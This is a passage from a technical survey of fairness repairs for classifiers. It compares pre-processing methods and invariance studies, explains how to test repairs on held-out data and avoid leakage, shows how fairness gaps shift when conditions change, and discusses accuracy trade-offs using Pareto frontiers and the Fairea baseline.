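The weights *λ* and *μ* balance the two terms. The second term makes two people with the same qualifications look the same even if they differ in sex or race, but it doesn't make the groups look alike on average. In the worked example, if the original score were the only unprotected feature, iFair could satisfy this term perfectly by leaving the score unchanged, and the TPR gap would stay at 0.45.

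Lahoti and colleagues compared iFair with learned fair representations on three versions of a small artificial dataset. iFair did better on accuracy, treating similar people alike and equal opportunity, while learned fair representations did better on demographic parity. Each version had only 100 data points, so this is weak evidence about TPR gaps, but it shows that a method without a group term can outperform one that has it.

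### Who decides which people are similar

All four methods rely on some measure of similarity, and the choice of measure affects who benefits.

| Method | Similarity measure | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover | Same rank within one's own group, feature by feature | Fixed by the method; the analyst chooses the features and *λ* |
| Learned fair representations | Weighted squared distance between a person's features and each prototype | The algorithm learns the weights from the data |
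| Optimized pre-processing | Penalty for each kind of change to a record | The practitioner |
| iFair | Distance between people's unprotected features | Domain experts decide which features are protected; the algorithm learns the weights |

The remover treats the best man and the best woman as equally good, which is reasonable if the test understates men's ability but wrong if the difference in scores reflects a real difference in ability. Learned weights avoid an arbitrary choice, but they can absorb any bias in the labels, which help determine them. Zemel and colleagues also allow separate weights for each group. In their example, high grades in economics predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sport predicts it in another.

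iFair depends heavily on the experts' list. If they mark sex as protected but leave in a job title held almost entirely by women, men and women with the same skills will still look different. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated features should ideally count too, but say that specifying them is usually beyond the experts' task.

### When hiding the group narrows error-rate gaps

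The remover and learned fair representations compare the groups' features without regard to labels. If they succeed completely, the transformed features have the same distribution in each group, and any classifier that sees only those features accepts the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Calmon and colleagues aim instead for equal shares of positive labels, and call balanced error rates "less relevant criteria" for a method that prepares data and does not build the classifier. Demographic parity is still a common target in newer work. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) separate group information from the rest during training and prove a limit on the demographic parity gap.

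When base rates differ, a useful classifier with equal selection rates must have unequal error rates. In the worked example, the lower bound given earlier implies that the larger error-rate gap is at least 0.13 when selection rates are equal. The remover leaves a gap of 0.147, which is close to that minimum.

Equal base rates remove this conflict but do not guarantee equal error rates. If both groups have base rate *p* and the same selection rate, then

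*p* × TPR gap + (1 − *p*) × FPR gap = 0.

If the transformed features hide the group and base rates are equal, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates are either both zero or of opposite sign. They are both zero only if the classifier separates qualified from unqualified people equally well in each group, as it does when the transformed features are equally informative in both.

Hiding only some of the group information can also help. Most gaps start out in the same direction as the difference in selection rates, as in the worked example, so hiding some of the information narrows them, while hiding all of it may reverse them.

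### The 2026 study of invariance

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, distinguish two ways of hiding group membership. Marginal invariance means that the transformed features have the same distribution in each group, which implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same label. It implies equalized odds, because if qualified people in both groups have the same distribution of features, a classifier using those features accepts the same share of them in each group, and likewise for unqualified people.

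To test this, they used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs and detecting an enlarged heart. They deliberately varied the base rates. For the tabular data, they compared the natural base rates with equal ones and with those left after deleting 50% or 75% of the positive records from the group with the lower base rate. For the X-rays, they deleted half of the women's positive records. They then hid group membership with normalizing flows, neural networks that learn reversible transformations of data.

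The next table gives averages over three training runs with half of the positive records deleted. The equalized-odds gap combines the differences in TPR and FPR.

| Task | AUC: none / marginal / class-conditional | Equalized-odds gap: none / marginal / class-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
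| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Marginal invariance reduced the difference in selection rates to 0.05 or less on every task, but it widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the seven. The clearest case of new bias was the Dutch census, where the gap rose from almost zero to 0.31 and the classifier became much less accurate. The gap narrowed on COMPAS and the X-ray tasks. On the X-ray tasks, group information was not fully removed, since a separate model could still predict the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because they also removed less group information than intended.

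Class-conditional invariance narrowed the gap on every task except Communities and Crime, where one group had very few records, and it lowered AUC by at most 0.03. It also remained effective when base rates changed. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on populations with increasingly unequal ones. The marginal model's selection-rate difference grew from 0.02 to 0.19, whereas the class-conditional model's equalized-odds gap went from 0.05 to 0.03.

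Deleting half of one group's positive records usually makes base rates more unequal than they really are, which probably exaggerates the harm from marginal invariance. The experiment also did not include any of the four methods above, so it is better evidence about their shared aim than about how each would perform.

Class-conditional invariance depends on correct labels, and it can hide real differences between people with the same label. For example, if women with a disease tend to have milder cases than men with it, the same transformed record may represent a mild case in a woman and a severe one in a man.

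Of the four methods, learned fair representations would be the easiest to adapt. An engineer could calculate the parity loss separately for people with positive and negative labels, which would bring the groups' average scores closer together within each label. The disparate impact remover is harder to adapt because it would have to rank people within their group and label, and new applicants don't have labels.

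### A perfect parity score from ruined data

FairPrep, the benchmark that Oldfield and colleagues built on the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, measures a dataset before and after each repair. It shows how a fairness measure can improve because a method has destroyed the data. Its results for learned fair representations follow.

| Dataset | Share of positive labels, before / after | Difference between groups, before / after | Ratio between groups, before / after |
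|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.239 / 0.095 | 0.195 / 0.043 | 0.360 / 0.601 |
| COMPAS | 0.530 / 0.031 | 0.135 / 0.008 | 0.788 / 0.786 |
| German Credit | 0.700 / 1 | 0.075 / 0 | 0.897 / 1 |

On German Credit, the method gave every borrower a positive label. This produced perfect parity, but a classifier trained on such data would approve everyone, with a TPR and an FPR of 1 in both groups. On COMPAS, only 161 of 5,278 people ended up with a positive label. The difference between the groups' positive-label rates almost disappeared because so few positive labels remained, but the ratio of those rates barely changed.

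A likely cause is that the new labels are the method's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. If the parity loss dominates, everyone gets nearly the same score and falls on the same side of the cut-off. Zemel and colleagues chose the weights of their loss terms on validation data and kept fairly high accuracy, so the collapse is not inevitable. Users of the method should compare the number of positive labels before and after, and reject the result if it has changed a lot.

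FairPrep also reports that the disparate impact remover brought little or no improvement, but its measures cannot support that conclusion. All but one of them compare only labels, and the remover changes only features. The exception, which measures how well a person's label agrees with those of similar people, is identical to three decimal places before and after the repair, so Oldfield and colleagues may not have calculated it on the repaired features.

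Optimized pre-processing did better, reducing the difference between groups from 0.195 to 0.050 on Adult and from 0.135 to 0.054 on COMPAS, while the overall share of positive labels hardly changed. None of these figures measures TPR or FPR, and the only trained classifier the paper reports results for used reweighing. Islam and colleagues also found that pre-processing methods tend to scale poorly to data with many features.

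### Transforming new applicants

A classifier trained on transformed features can only be used on new applicants if their features are transformed the same way. Reweighting or relabeling the training data does not require this extra step.

Skipping the step can undo the repair. In the worked example, a lender could get equal selection rates by setting its cut-off on the repaired score at 0.43. If it then applied that cut-off to applicants' original scores, it would accept everyone in A who scored 0.55 and reject everyone in B who scored 0.40, which would bring back the TPR gap of 0.45.

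The disparate impact remover also needs to know each applicant's group. In the test score example, a man who scores 500 gets a repaired score of 625, but a woman who scores 500 gets 437.5. If the applicant's group is unknown, the lender cannot tell which repaired score applies. Leaving the score at 500 would put a man who outscored about 98% of men at only the 63rd percentile of the repaired scale. Guessing the group from other features would be worse than leaving the score alone if the guess was wrong.

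Optimized pre-processing has the same requirement and two complications. An applicant has no label yet, so the method averages over both possible labels, weighted by their probabilities given the applicant's group and features. And because the change is random, two identical applicants can receive different records and therefore different decisions. If the classifier must not see the group, Calmon and colleagues add a condition that the new label may depend on the group only through the new features. This condition makes the optimisation harder, and the method still uses the group to transform each applicant.

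Calmon and colleagues accept that using group membership to make predictions may count as disparate treatment, the US legal term for intentional discrimination. An employer who adds points to one sex's test scores before giving them to a classifier could face the same charge.

The other two methods are easier to use when a person's group is unknown. Learned fair representations can map a new person to the prototypes using only their features, unless the analyst chose separate weights for each group. iFair can run on data without a protected column, and Lahoti and colleagues found that changing a person's group barely affected their representation.

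An organisation that releases repaired data must therefore also release the transformation and say whether it requires group membership. If recipients cannot collect that information, weights or a representation that works without it are safer choices.

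## Testing the repair on held-out data

A repair can close a gap on the records used to compute it but not on other records. A valid test therefore needs held-out data, meaning records that were not used to compute the repair or to train or tune the classifier.

### The procedure

The order of the steps matters, because most faulty tests do the right things too early or too late.

1. Split the original records into training, validation and test data, for instance 60%, 20% and 20%, dividing every group-label cell in the same proportions. Keep all records of one person in the same part.
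2. Compute the weights, copies, synthetic records, new labels or feature transformation from the training data alone. A feature transformation must then run on the validation and test features too, with the settings learned from the training data.
3. Train the classifier at several repair strengths, and choose the strength and the decision threshold on the validation data.
4. Measure the TPR and FPR gaps once on the test data, with their original labels and proportions.
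5. Repeat all of this with new random splits, and run an unrepaired classifier on the same splits for comparison.
6. Report the average gaps, their spread, and the share of splits in which both gaps were within tolerance.

If the classifier will score next year's applicants, it is also worth testing it on the most recent year's records, because random splits mix old and new cases.

Strength and threshold work best when tuned together. Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, vary the strength of reweighing with the formula

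weight = (1 − *λ*) + *λ* × full weight,

where *λ* = 0 means no repair and *λ* = 1 a full one. The table applies it to the Kamiran–Calders weights in the worked example.

| Strength *λ* | Threshold | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.283 |
| 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| 0.56 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.133 | −0.067 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.083 |

No repair strength meets the 0.10 tolerance at a classification threshold of 0.5, but half strength meets it at 0.45. A fair comparison would also tune the threshold of the unrepaired classifier, which meets the tolerance at 0.4.

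Choosing the best of many settings by their validation results makes the chosen setting look better than it is. Suppose 20 settings all have a true gap of 0.10, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05. The smallest absolute gap measured among the 20 will then be about 0.02 on average. Settings measured on the same validation records share some of their error, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Engineers should therefore use the test data only once, because changing the repair after a poor test result turns the test data into more validation data.

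The test set also has to be large enough. In the worked example, a test set of 20% of the data contains 60 qualified members of A and 20 of B. Suppose a repaired classifier accepts the top two score bands in both groups and has a TPR gap of 0.05 over all 1,000 people. If the lender drew many test sets of this size from the same people, only about 70% would show a TPR gap within 0.10 of zero, even though the classifier never changed. The share of splits within tolerance therefore depends on the size of the test set as well as on the repair. A report should give this share alongside the gap computed from everyone's held-out predictions and that gap's confidence interval.

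### How test data leak into the repair

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the repair or the training. The clearest example is oversampling before the split. Suppose an engineer makes two extra copies of each of B's 100 qualified members, so that each of the four cells holds 300 records, and then moves a random 20% of the records to the test set. If one of the copied records is in the test set, the probability that at least one of the two records identical to it is in the training data is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

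A classifier can score well on such a test by matching people to their copies in the training data. For example, one might give each person the label of the most similar training record from the same group. If the features are useless for predicting who is qualified and no two people have the same features, its TPR on new people would be about 0.50 in A and 0.25 in B, matching the base rates. On the leaky test set, A's TPR would stay at 0.50 because the engineer copied nobody in A, but B's would be about 0.97. The measured gap (A minus B) would be −0.47 instead of the true 0.25.

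Splitting the data after applying SMOTE can cause a milder form of leakage, because a real person's record may end up in the test set while a synthetic record generated partly from it is in the training set.

FairPrep, the benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, repairs and stores the whole dataset, then splits it 70/15/15 when it trains a model. With reweighing, this leaks little information from the test data into the training data, because only four weights carry over. A repair that changes labels is a bigger problem because it changes the test labels too. On German Credit, learned fair representations made every label positive, so a classifier that accepts everyone would have perfect accuracy on the stored data.

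Oldfield and colleagues reported results for one classifier, a logistic regression on Adult that used reweighing. They measured it at 99 thresholds. Most fairness measures stayed closer to zero than before the repair, but the average odds difference still fluctuated. These results are reasonable evidence about selection rates but weaker evidence about error rates.

Weighting the test set is a different mistake. In FairPrep's comparison of datasets before and after repair, reweighing cuts the difference in positive-label rates between groups to exactly zero on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The formula for the weights guarantees that zero, however well or badly classifiers trained on the data perform.

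Mistakenly applying the training weights to test data doesn't change TPRs or FPRs, because everyone in a group-label cell has the same weight and it cancels out. It does distort selection rates and accuracy. If the lender in the worked example applied the Kamiran–Calders weights to its test data, the original classifier's selection-rate gap would drop from 0.458 to 0.35 even though no decision had changed. Its accuracy would fall from 0.79 to 0.746, while the reweighed classifier's would rise from 0.76 to 0.772. The repair would therefore appear to raise accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by three.

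Applying preferential sampling to the test set also distorts the error rates, because the method chooses records by score within each cell. The repaired classifier's measured TPR gap would change from −0.133 to 0.083, which would wrongly appear to be within a tolerance of 0.10, and its measured FPR gap would change from −0.067 to 0.236.

### Repairs that fail on new records

Agrawal and colleagues asked how well repairs hold up on records outside the training data. They ran nine experiments, each with 100 train-test splits from ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation. All nine used random forests with default settings and compared three repairs:

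- the Kamiran–Calders weights;
- a post-processing method from Hardt and colleagues that changes some predictions to equalise TPRs and FPRs;
- NLinProg, their own post-processing method, which changes predictions to balance accuracy against a chosen fairness measure.

| Dataset | Groups | Rate compared |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | Positive predictive value |
| German Credit | Marital status | False omission rate |
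| Bank Marketing | Gender | False omission rate |
| COMPAS | Race | FPR |
| Loan Defaults | Sex | False omission rate |
| Student Performance | Sex | False-negative rate |
| Communities and Crime | Race | FPR |
| Framingham Heart Study | Sex | False omission rate |
| Medical Expenditure | Race | False omission rate |

The false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that are wrong. "Gender" for Bank Marketing is probably a mistake, since the public file has no gender column.

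For each split, Agrawal and colleagues divided the smaller of the two groups' rates by the larger, so that 1 meant equality, and compared this ratio before and after the repair. No repair reached equality on Adult, Loan Defaults, Framingham or Medical Expenditure. Some had essentially no effect, including the equalized-odds method on COMPAS. In nearly every experiment the results varied widely between splits, and in many splits the repaired classifier was less fair than the original. The uncertainty in the fairness ratio was usually about ten times that in accuracy. The researchers saw the same behaviour with two public toolkits and wrote their own implementations of the methods to rule out software errors.

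The experiments give strong reason not to trust a single split, but they provide less evidence about TPR and FPR gaps than the paper's title suggests. Only three of the nine experiments compare error rates, and the four in which every repair fell short all compare how often predictions turn out to be right. The Kamiran–Calders weights were also at a disadvantage because they target none of the rates compared and may have little effect on random forests.

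Ratios add further noise when rates are low. If two groups, each with 200 unqualified people, have four and six false positives, the ratio of their FPRs is 0.67. If one error moved from the second group to the first, the ratio would be 1, though each group's FPR would change by only 0.005.

#### The bias-variance explanation

Agrawal and colleagues explain the scatter as a trade-off between bias and variance. They consider an objective that combines prediction errors with a penalty for unfairness, and derive how much its measured value varies from sample to sample. The part that comes from the penalty is

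*w*² × (*k*_A² × *v*_A / *π*_A + *k*_B² × *v*_B / *π*_B) / *m*,

where *w* is the weight on fairness, *m* the number of records and *π* each group's share of them. *v* is the variance within a group of the outcome being compared, such as acceptance, and *k* measures how strongly the penalty reacts to that group's rate. Giving fairness more weight increases this term, and so does a rare group.

For a difference in selection rates, *k* is 1 or −1, and with *w* = 1 the expression is the squared standard error of the gap. The theorem therefore describes noise in measuring a fixed classifier. The claim that a repaired classifier is itself less stable is plausible, because training on a noisier objective should give more variable results, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

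By Agrawal and colleagues' formula, the variance grows in inverse proportion to a group's share, so a group a quarter as large has about twice the standard deviation. Their paper mistakenly says that the standard deviation itself grows in inverse proportion to the share. In simulations with 20,000 records, they confirmed that the FPR ratio became much less stable as one group became rarer.

#### Partial repair

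A weaker repair may do better on new records if a stronger one adds more noise. Partial repairs gave fairer classifiers than full ones in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, which is a reason to test intermediate strengths but not to assume they are better.

A separate test on Adult applied all three methods to a logistic regression at gradually increasing strength and compared positive predictive values. Reweighing had almost no effect. The equalized-odds method steadily worsened both accuracy and fairness, which is unsurprising because it targets different rates. NLinProg, which targeted the measured quantity, improved fairness but reduced accuracy somewhat. None of the three methods came close to equality.

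### Sensitivity to methods, data errors and models

Islam and colleagues compared 18 variants of 13 fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Seven of the variants are pre-processing methods, and none of them targets TPRs or FPRs. Three are described in earlier sections. Two relabel records to remove the group's causal influence on the label, either along every causal path or only along the direct one. The last two add and delete records until the label no longer depends on the features the analyst considers illegitimate, given the legitimate ones.

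The table converts their averages over five-fold cross-validation into absolute gaps, with logistic regression as the classifier.

| Method | Adult: TPR / FPR gap | COMPAS: TPR / FPR gap | German Credit: TPR / FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.15 |
| Kamiran–Calders | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.18 |
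| Optimized pre-processing | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Causal relabelling, all paths | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Causal relabelling, direct path | 0.20 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.35 |
| Adding and deleting records, by logical constraints | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 0.06 / 0.09 |
| Adding and deleting records, by matrix factorisation | 0.13 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.11 |

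Both gaps narrowed in 13 of the 21 combinations. Only the Kamiran–Calders method and optimized pre-processing narrowed both gaps on all three datasets, which is better than their aims would suggest.

The Kamiran–Calders result on Adult needs a caveat because the repaired classifier found only 21% of the high earners, compared with 56% without a repair. When both groups' TPRs are very low, the gap between them must be small. The classifier's accuracy was 0.77, whereas Yu and colleagues got 0.84 on Adult with the same weights, so something in the set-up evidently made this classifier much stricter.

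#### Errors in the training data

To test the effect of bad records, Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS training data in three ways. They swapped each person's age with their number of prior convictions, rescaled the conviction counts and added noise to the ages, or deleted race and reoffending values and filled them in with standard software. Each time, the errors affected 50% of African-American defendants and 10% of the others.

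Accuracy usually fell by 5% to 10% for methods that act before or during training. It fell by only another 2% to 4% for the Kamiran–Calders method, but the repair had already reduced that method's accuracy considerably. Post-processing methods lost less accuracy, and did so mainly when race and labels were missing.

The paper concludes that pre-processing generalises poorly when data contain errors, but its detailed results are more favourable. Methods that target demographic parity typically stayed within 5% of the fairness they had reached on clean data, and optimized pre-processing was among the least affected. The drops of 8% to 20% came from methods that target error rates, all of them in-processing. Changes were unpredictable for measures that a method does not target. None of the seven pre-processing variants targets TPR or FPR gaps, so a practitioner who cares about those gaps can't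 rely on the 5% figure.

#### The choice of model

Islam and colleagues paired each repair on Adult with five models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier with 33 neighbours and a small neural network. They tuned every model for performance on the unrepaired data, which may explain part of the variation they found between models, and they advise tuning again on the repaired data. A developer who switches models after the test should therefore rerun the whole procedure.

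#### Sample size and stability

With training samples of 100 to 36,000 records from the Adult dataset, most methods gave stable results from about 1,000 records upwards. The Kamiran–Calders method reached its best balance of accuracy and fairness with as few as 100.

Most methods also varied little over ten random splits of Adult, though slightly more on measures they did not target. The size of the test data explains much of the apparent conflict with Agrawal and colleagues. A third of Adult contains roughly 600 high-earning women, enough to measure a TPR gap with a standard error near 0.02. A tenth of German Credit, the size of one fold in tenfold cross-validation, contains about 11 bad risks among the borrowers usually coded as women. At an FPR of 0.5, the standard error of the FPR gap is then about 0.19.

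Islam and colleagues report similar results on their other two datasets. But on a third of German Credit, the standard error of the FPR gap is still about 0.10, so a "stable" result there is not precise enough to check a tolerance of 0.05.

### When conditions change

Held-out records from the same dataset can test a repair only under the conditions in which the data were collected. The next table shows results for the repaired classifier that accepts the top two score bands in each group when group B changes in four ways and group A stays the same.

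| Change in group B | TPR in B | TPR gap | FPR in B | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.233 | 0.083 |
| Base rate rises from 0.25 to 0.50, with the same features within each label | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.233 | 0.083 |
| 50 middle-band people become low-band people, and only 8% of them are now qualified | 0.714 | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.190 |
| A new form gives 50 middle-band people low scores, though 40% are still qualified | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.183 |
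| 200 of the 250 low-band people stop applying | 0.952 | −0.102 | 0.603 | −0.287 |

A change in the base rate alone does not affect either gap. But it does harm if the developer retrains on the new data with the old weights, because those weights no longer match the cell counts.

Shifts in features are more dangerous. If 50 people in B lose income in a recession and become worse risks, the scores remain correct, but the TPR gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.10. If instead a new application form stops counting overtime pay, the same 50 people appear riskier although their actual risk hasn't changed, and the gap grows to 0.25.

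The last row covers a change in who is recorded. A lender might start recruiting applicants through brokers who send only the stronger candidates from B. Most of B's unqualified applicants then come from the bands that the classifier accepts, and both gaps change sign even though the records are accurate and the classifier is unchanged.

### Tests across years and places

Hospital data confirm that gaps change over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained random forests on 172,345 operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tracked the models' performance on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Meanwhile, readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases, and women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%.

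The FPR gap between women and men widened in all three models. The gap between black and white patients widened in the pneumonia model. Davis and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models whenever their scores became unreliable for patients as a whole. Six updates to the readmission model returned the FPR gap between the sexes to about its original size. Two updates to the mortality model undid part of the widening, and four updates to the pneumonia model made no difference to it. Recalibration that ignores the groups apparently can't be relied on to maintain a repair. However, none of these models had been given a fairness repair, so the study measured how gaps change over time without testing how long a repair lasts.

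*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes income classifiers trained on data from 80,000 Californians, tuned on three other states and tested on 11 more. The white share of residents in the test states ranged from 68% to 95%. A model trained with an equalized-odds constraint and a post-processed model both exceeded the target gap in every test state. A method designed to keep the gap stable as the racial mix changes came closest to the target. The comparison did not include pre-processing.

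In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for failures. They estimated the causal relations in six datasets, generated similar artificial datasets from slightly different versions of those relations, and searched for pairs of datasets on which the same practice gave different TPR gaps. One post-processing repair held in only five of 15 cases, and another in only two.

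They also tested feature selection, a common step in preparing data. On artificial versions of a heart-disease dataset with altered base rates, one selection rule widened the gap by 0.16 in one version and narrowed it by 0.06 in another. The same rules had looked much more consistent on the original datasets. A search for the worst case will find more failures than ordinary use would, so these counts don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

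The recent studies support the older finding that a small gap on one dataset may not last, but none of them tests a reweighed, resampled or relabelled training set across years, hospitals or states. Parikh and colleagues came closest. They found that hiding the group within each label still worked when base rates changed, but hiding it overall did not. *ShapShift* (2026) splits US census data into 255 datasets, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in every state and Puerto Rico, so a researcher could repair one and test on the rest. In medicine, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* recommends testing on external data from other institutions, but adds that even this is weaker evidence than following a model in use.

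### Signs that a repair has not held

Some of these signs appear during testing and others only after the classifier is in use.

- The gap is within tolerance on the validation data and outside it on the test data. The developer probably tried too many settings, and a new attempt needs new test data.
- Across splits, the repair widens the gap about as often as it narrows it. A small average gap then says little about the one classifier that the organisation will use.
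- The gap has changed sign and is outside the tolerance on the other side.
- The gap is small because the classifier now accepts or rejects nearly everyone.
- One group's missed cases increase while overall accuracy stays the same, a pattern that *Reweighting is not Harmless* reports from simulations with six kinds of classifier.
- The gap is within tolerance at the tested threshold but not at nearby ones that the operator may use.
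- A group's selection rate or spread of scores drifts away from its values in the test. Operators can see this at once, whereas a lender may wait years for repayment labels.
- New records have different group-label counts from those behind the weights. The developer should then recompute the repair and test it again before retraining the live classifier.

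## Measuring the cost in accuracy

Repairing the training data to narrow a gap usually lowers the classifier's accuracy against the recorded labels. To judge whether the loss is reasonable, an auditor needs to compare the repaired model's accuracy with the best that any method could reach at the same gap, and with that of simpler alternatives, such as changing the thresholds of an unrepaired model.

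### Why equal error rates usually cost accuracy

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if scores are calibrated in each group, the same threshold minimises the expected cost of errors in every group:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, so a threshold of 0.5 maximises it. Equalising error rates between groups with different score distributions usually means moving at least one group's threshold away from 0.5. The classifier then predicts the less likely outcome for everyone in that group who scores between 0.5 and the new threshold. Accepting a person whose score *s* is below 0.5 loses 1 − 2*s* correct predictions on average. In the worked example, accepting the 100 members of group B who score 0.40 gains 40 correct predictions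 and loses 60, so overall accuracy falls from 0.79 to 0.77.

Narrowing the gaps does not always reduce accuracy. A perfect classifier has no gaps to close, and the most accurate thresholds sometimes give equal error rates, as with the calibrated scores constructed earlier. The original model may also be less accurate than it could be, leaving room to improve accuracy and narrow the gaps together. If the recorded labels are biased, a fall in measured accuracy may not be a real loss.

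Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of how much the decisions worsen. Suppose the lender in the worked example considers rejecting a qualified applicant twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one. The formula then gives a threshold of 1/3 for everyone, which narrows the TPR gap to 0.05. Accuracy is two percentage points lower than with a threshold of 0.5, but these decisions are the best available by the lender's own standards.

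### The Pareto frontier

One classifier dominates another if it is more accurate and its gap is no larger, or if its gap is smaller and it is no less accurate. The classifiers that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier, which gives the best accuracy attainable at each gap.

The table gives the frontier for the worked example, with the limit applied to the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. Thresholds can differ between groups, and decisions within a score band can be random. The top band is always accepted and the bottom band always rejected.

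| Largest gap allowed | Share of A's middle band accepted | Share of B's middle band accepted | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100% | 0% | 0.790 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% | 0.780 |
| 0.117 | 100% | 83% | 0.773 |
| 0.05 | 43% | 74% | 0.770 |
| 0 | 0% | 67% | 0.767 |

Exact equalized odds therefore lowers accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The Kamiran–Calders weights lower it by three points and still leave a gap of 0.133, where the best accuracy on the frontier is 0.774. FairBalance comes much closer to the frontier, with an accuracy of 0.770 at a gap of 0.083, where the best possible is 0.771.

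Each further reduction in the gap tends to lower accuracy more. In the table, narrowing the gap by 0.10 lowers accuracy by 0.50 points at first and by 0.57 points once the gap is below 0.117. Zeng and colleagues prove in general that, for measures such as the TPR gap, the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the gap. To see why, suppose one classifier has a gap of 0.40 and an error rate of 20%, and another has no gap and an error rate of 24%. Tossing a coin to decide which of them handles each case gives a gap of 0.20 and an error rate of 22%. The best classifier with a gap of 0.20 must do at least that well, so the first half of the reduction can't raise the error rate more than the second half does.

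With finely graded scores, the loss of accuracy rises more steeply than in the table. The first people whose decisions change have scores very near 0.5, where either decision is almost equally likely to be right, so the first reductions in the gap lose very little accuracy. Later reductions change decisions for people with scores further from 0.5, whose original decisions were probably right. It is therefore normal for a lender to lose a lot of accuracy when closing the last few hundredths of a gap, and this doesn't mean the repair is faulty.

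### The Fairea baseline

The frontier is the best that any repair can do. Fairea, which Max Hort and others proposed in 2021, sets a minimum. It replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the more common label in the data, does the same for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, and averages the results over many repetitions. Plotting accuracy against the gap at each step gives a line. A useful repair should have a smaller gap than the line at the same accuracy, or higher accuracy at the same gap.

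In the worked example, the more common label is negative. If Fairea replaces a share *m* of all predictions,

TPR gap = 0.45 × (1 − *m*); accuracy = 0.79 − 0.19*m*.

Reaching a TPR gap of 0.05 requires *m* = 0.89, which lowers accuracy to 0.62. The gap closes because the classifier now rejects almost everyone. B's TPR falls from 0.40 to 0.04, so the qualified people whom the repair was meant to help are far worse off. A classifier that ignored all information about applicants could achieve the same result, so a repair that does no better is worthless.

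Fairea sorts repairs into five regions.

| Region | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | narrows |
| Good trade-off | falls | narrows, and the result beats the baseline |
| Poor trade-off | falls | narrows, but the result does not beat the baseline |
| Inverted | rises | widens |
| Lose-lose | falls | widens |

Passing this test is weak evidence that a repair is good. In the example, reducing the TPR gap to 0.05 lowers accuracy by two points on the frontier and by 17 on the baseline, so a repair could lose eight times as much accuracy as necessary and still rate as a good trade-off. Even so, *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023), which proposes its own repair, reports that most existing methods have a poor trade-off by this standard.

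### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of this kind in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They applied 17 methods to eight tasks: Adult and COMPAS by sex and by race, German Credit by sex and by age, Bank Marketing by age, and a US survey of medical spending by race. They tested each method with seven kinds of model (logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks). One method did not run on two of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model, each repeated on 50 random splits.

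The methods significantly reduced predictive performance in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 measures, and significantly reduced accuracy in 66%. They significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, averaged over four measures. The rate of improvement was 52% for the true-positive rate gap and 50% for the absolute average odds difference. Both performance and fairness got worse in 25% of cases.

The 53% and 46% figures come from comparing averages over 50 runs, while the 25% counts single runs and includes any decline, however small. All 50 splits draw on the same records, so small differences look significant more easily than they should. Chen and colleagues classify 42% of cases as large falls in performance, but they measure size relative to the variation between runs, so a "large" fall could be one percentage point or ten.

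The results for individual methods are more useful to someone choosing a repair. The table gives average ranks among the 17 methods, where 1 is best and 9 is the middle. The last column shows how many times each method had the best trade-off by Fairea's measure, including ties.

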